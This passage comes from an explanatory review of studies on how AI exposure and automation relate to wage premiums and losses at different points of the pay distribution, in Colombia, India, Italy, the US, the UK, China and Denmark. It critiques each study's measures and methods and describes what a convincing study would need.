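Both scores are measured in standard deviations. In the quantile version, β is 0.014 at the 10th percentile and 0.269 at the 90th. Where adoption is one standard deviation higher, the premium for augmentable work is about 1 percent larger at the bottom and 31 percent larger at the top. These are conditional quantiles, so a high earner here is someone well paid compared with others of similar education, experience and type of job.

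The adoption score contains no information about AI. Espinal Maya calculated it for 677 combinations of sector and occupation group from the share of workers in formal jobs (30 percent of the score), average education (25 percent), the share in large firms (25 percent) and average income (20 percent). Two groups with the same values on these measures would get the same score even if only one used AI. The study then uses the score to predict pay, although the score already includes income and the other three measures are also correlated with high pay.

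This could produce the whole pattern even in a country where nobody used AI. In the invented example below, pay is in millions of pesos a month, and the tutor and the doctor do augmentable work.

| | "Adoption" score | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street vendor | Low | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Self-employed tutor | Low | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Machine operator in a large factory | High | 1.5 | 3.0 |
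| Doctor in a large hospital | High | 2.0 | 9.0 |

At the 10th percentile of wages, augmentable work pays 33 percent more whether the adoption score is low or high. At the 90th percentile, it pays 50 percent more where the score is low and 200 percent more where it is high. This gap at the top arises because large formal employers have longer pay scales for professionals, but a regression would show it as a premium that grows with "adoption" only for high earners.

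The paper's figures also conflict. The average β is 0.014 in the main table but 0.147 in the text, and for formal workers it is 0.051 in the table but 0.164 in the text. Adding a constant for each sector turns the table's average negative, at −0.014. The quantile results seem to match the larger average, because a coefficient averaged over all quantiles should roughly equal the effect on the mean, and a steady rise from 0.014 to 0.269 averages about 0.14. The quantile estimates therefore probably come from a different version of the calculation than the main table, and they are weak evidence on whether the premium in that table rises with pay.

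In one check, Espinal Maya randomly shuffled the augmentability scores among occupations, and the effect disappeared. This shows that the content of an occupation matters for pay, but not that AI is the reason. Another check predicted adoption from how much capital each sector used in 2018 and 2019. This isolates AI's effect only if capital-intensive sectors had no other reason to pay professionals well, which is hard to believe. Running the same regression on pay data from before 2022 would be more informative. If the premium already existed then, generative AI did not cause it.

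The survey covers 105,517 workers, but the regressions use only the 71,167 with complete data, mainly because education is missing for many of the others. All the data come from 2024. Espinal Maya acknowledges that the study lacks data on firms' use of AI and that a single year of data limits causal claims. Either limitation makes the paper's conclusion that AI increases inequality much too strong.

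### India: a premium for the job

*The Privilege of Exposure* uses a sounder method for its question, influence-function regressions on the monthly pay of 45,757 salaried Indian graduates in 2025, so "high earner" means someone with high pay among all salaried graduates. It compares people in the same district and adjusts for age and sex. The table shows the extra pay associated with an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI on the Felten scores.

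| Percentile | Coefficient | Approximate premium |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.135 | 14% |
| 25th | 0.224 | 25% |
| 50th | 0.283 | 33% |
| 75th | 0.188 | 21% |
| 90th | 0.136 | 15% |

The premium peaks at about 0.32 near the 40th percentile, where clerical and junior professional jobs are common.

The wage premium for exposed jobs does not measure AI's effect on their pay. Software developers earned more than most other graduates long before ChatGPT, because programming is difficult and employers wanted more of it. Suppose exposed jobs paid 40 percent more than other jobs in 2021 and 33 percent more in 2025. A survey from 2025 alone would show the 33 percent premium, but not that exposed workers' wages had fallen about 5 percent relative to everyone else's. Azar and colleagues found a relative loss of about that size in the United States, where exposed jobs still pay more on average.

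The premium also depends on how researchers score exposure. With an International Labour Organization index that focuses on what AI could automate, the same graduates have no clear linear premium. Pay rises with the index up to about one standard deviation above the average occupation, then falls, because the most automatable jobs are clerical.

The survey covers almost 83,000 employed graduates, but only a little over half have the regular salaried pay that the regressions use. The sample excludes graduates who work for themselves or have no job.

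The paper predicts that AI will widen the earnings gap between castes because upper-caste graduates hold more of the exposed jobs. This follows only if AI raises pay in those jobs. If AI lowers it, as in the American data, the same facts imply that the gap among employed graduates will narrow. The paper also warns that exposed jobs do not necessarily use AI, and that adoption in India is still limited outside IT and finance.

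### Italy: the premium before generative AI

Brunetti and Mussida (2025), in *AI occupational exposure and wage distribution*, used the same influence-function method on about 12 million records of Italian employees' weekly pay. Their main finding is a U-shaped pattern across the pay distribution. If 10 percent of employees moved from less to more exposed occupations, pay would rise by 3.4 percent at the 10th percentile, 1.7 percent at the median and 5.1 percent at the 90th. They conclude that AI could widen the gap between low and high earners.

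The data run from 2011 to 2019, so generative AI cannot have affected the results. The exposure index comes from a 2013 survey that asked workers how much their jobs involve things like mathematics, problem solving, creative thinking and teamwork. Physicists score highest and street vendors of services lowest. The index probably measures how skilled a job is more than how AI will affect it.

Strictly speaking, the U-shaped headline figures also apply only to agriculture, which employs 0.5 percent of the sample. The regression lets the premium differ between sectors and uses agriculture as the reference, so the figure for any other sector is the headline figure plus that sector's adjustment.

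| Sector | Share of employees | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.5% | +3.4% | +1.7% | +5.1% |
| Manufacturing | 22.0% | +0.9% | +1.1% | +7.4% |
| Real estate and business services | 15.8% | +2.5% | +1.8% | +3.2% |
| Wholesale and retail | 14.8% | +0.6% | +0.8% | +4.7% |
| Public administration and other services | 14.6% | +1.9% | +1.3% | +0.3% |
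| Finance and insurance | 1.9% | −0.1% | +0.1% | +6.8% |

In manufacturing, retail and finance, the premium goes almost entirely to top earners. In public administration, top earners get almost no premium, perhaps because public pay scales limit high salaries.

These results are a useful baseline because they show that, in several Italian sectors, AI-exposed work already paid a much larger premium at the top of the wage distribution than at the bottom years before ChatGPT. A study with data only from after 2022 could find the same gap and wrongly attribute it to AI. This is a serious risk in the Colombian study.

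### Earlier automation: losses in the upper part of each group

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, measured changes in pay instead of premiums. They start from the fact that some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, because of a union contract, a licence, or an employer that pays extra to keep staff motivated. Economists call the excess a rent, which does not include higher pay for scarce skills or unpleasant conditions.

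Suppose two similar workers could each earn $20 an hour in an ordinary job. One does, and the other earns $30 doing a different task under a union contract. A machine could do either task for $25 an hour. The firm automates the $30 task and leaves the $20 task alone, so the better-paid worker must take an ordinary job at $20. Society loses too, because the machine uses $25 of resources to replace a worker whose time is worth only $20 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of such wage premiums rent dissipation.

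The theory predicts that within a group of similar workers, those at the bottom lose only what the whole group loses, because they earn no rents. Those further up lose their rents as well. Losses may be smaller again at the very top if machines cannot do some of the best-paid tasks.

To look for this pattern, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the same 500 US demographic groups as in their 2022 work and the grouped quantile method of Chetverikov and his co-authors. They calculated how much each percentile of pay within each group changed between 1980 and 2016, then compared groups that lost many tasks to automation with groups that lost few. For every 10 percentage points of lost tasks:

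- wages between the 5th and 40th percentiles fell by about 16 percent;
- wages between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25 to 30 percent;
- wages at the 99th percentile fell by about as much as those at the bottom.

Automation thus narrowed pay gaps within the groups it affected but widened the gaps between those groups and others. By their estimate, automation explains 52 percent of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980, and a fifth of that came from lost rents. The lost rents also offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation.

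A high earner in this study is someone who earns a lot compared with people of the same education, age, sex, race and country of birth. A man at the 80th percentile of those who left school at 18 might be a unionised factory worker with middling pay by national standards, so the result does not mean that automation hurt the best-paid Americans.

Several checks support the explanation. The pattern remained after Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey of working conditions to adjust pay for job quality, and after they accounted for minimum wages. They also measured rents directly, for example by how rarely people quit a job, and found that automation moved exposed groups out of high-rent jobs. But the percentiles cover only people with a wage, and many men without degrees stopped working over these decades. If the lowest-paid were the most likely to stop working, losses at the bottom were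 larger than the estimates.

Nobody knows whether AI will work the same way. The study counts only routine tasks as automated, and AI can do many tasks that aren't routine. But the same reasoning applies whenever firms compare the cost of a machine with the wage they pay, so a large bank may have more reason to automate the work of an analyst on $150,000 than a charity has to automate similar work by an analyst on $70,000. The study by Azar and colleagues offers a hint of this, since starting wages fell more than twice as steeply with exposure at firms with more than 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50. This could be because large firms usually pay more for the same work, although they may also have adopted AI sooner.

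If AI mainly replaces codified rather than tacit knowledge, the largest wage losses within an occupation should be near the bottom, among juniors, whereas if it mainly removes rents, they should be in the upper middle. We could distinguish these explanations with a good quantile study of each occupation.

### Results for other kinds of high and low earners

Some studies split workers into groups instead of estimating quantiles. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), an Apollo paper, compared 321 US occupations before and after 2023 and found losses only below the top wage quarter. According to Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026), pay fell relative to less exposed occupations by 10.7 percent in the bottom quarter, 5.4 percent in the second and 4.0 percent in the third.

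This is a change over time, so it is more relevant than the premiums in Colombia, India and Italy. But only 11 occupations count as highly exposed, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). The quarters probably rank occupations by pay, in which case each has fewer than three highly exposed occupations on average. One bad year for customer service staff could produce much of the loss at the bottom.

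British evidence points the other way for less-qualified workers. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Employee Pay in the United Kingdom*, Schulz, Valizade and colleagues (2025) matched surveys of employers and employees, and asked workers how often they interact with AI. Frequent use was associated with higher pay among people with few qualifications, according to the Institute for the Future of Work, and the gains were more evenly spread where employees had a say over pay. Unlike the Colombian study, this one measures workers' use of AI. However, it ranks people by qualification rather than pay. Also, someone without qualifications who uses AI all day probably has an unusual job for their background, and that job might pay more even without AI.

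*AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) linked 1.6 million advertisements for AI-related jobs in China to a household survey from 2016 to 2022. An extra 1,000 AI advertisements in a city was associated with wages about 0.2 to 0.3 percent higher. The increase was about 0.5 to 0.7 percent for women and not measurable for men. Women's gains were concentrated in less skilled service jobs, which suggests some benefit for lower earners, but the study compared workers by sex and occupation, not by position in the wage distribution. The wage data also end in the year ChatGPT appeared, so the results cover places where firms hired people to build and run earlier kinds of AI.

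### What a convincing study would need

The main studies differ in whom they rank, what they compare and how they measure technology.

| Study | Who counts as a high earner | Period | Measure of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espinal Maya | Someone well paid for their background and type of job | 2024 only | Formality, education, firm size and income |
| *The Privilege of Exposure* | Someone well paid among salaried graduates | 2025 only | What AI could do |
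| Brunetti and Mussida | Someone well paid among all employees | 2011–2019, pooled | Skills and activities in a 2013 survey |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Someone well paid within their demographic group | Change, 1980–2016 | Automation of routine tasks |
| Edlich and Slok | Probably someone in a well-paid occupation | Change, 2015–2025 | Use of Claude |

A convincing study would record which workers or firms use AI and when they started. Because people choose whether to adopt AI, the best evidence would come from a staggered introduction, like the one at the customer support company, combined with pay records. The study would also have to compare whole occupations or regions, because comparing users with non-users would miss any fall in the market wage for both groups.

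Measuring AI's effect on the wage distribution would require wage percentiles for several years before and after ChatGPT's release. Researchers could then subtract the earlier wage premium and check whether wages at the top and bottom of exposed occupations were already diverging. Percentiles describe the distribution, so researchers would have to follow the same workers over time to learn what happened to those who started at the bottom.

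It would also have to correct for people without a wage, for example by reporting a range of results under different assumptions about what they would have earned. In Colombia it would have to track moves between formal and informal work, because an office clerk who loses a formal job may still earn an income from informal work.

Denmark comes closest to having the data needed for a quantile study. The earnings records that Humlum and Vestergaard used could also show whether pay changed differently at the 10th and 90th percentiles. But their surveys of chatbot use cover only about 2,300 workers per occupation. If half of them use chatbots, the best-paid tenth of non-users in a typical occupation is only about 115 people, so the estimates at the top would be rough. A survey several times larger, continued past 2024, could give a much clearer answer.
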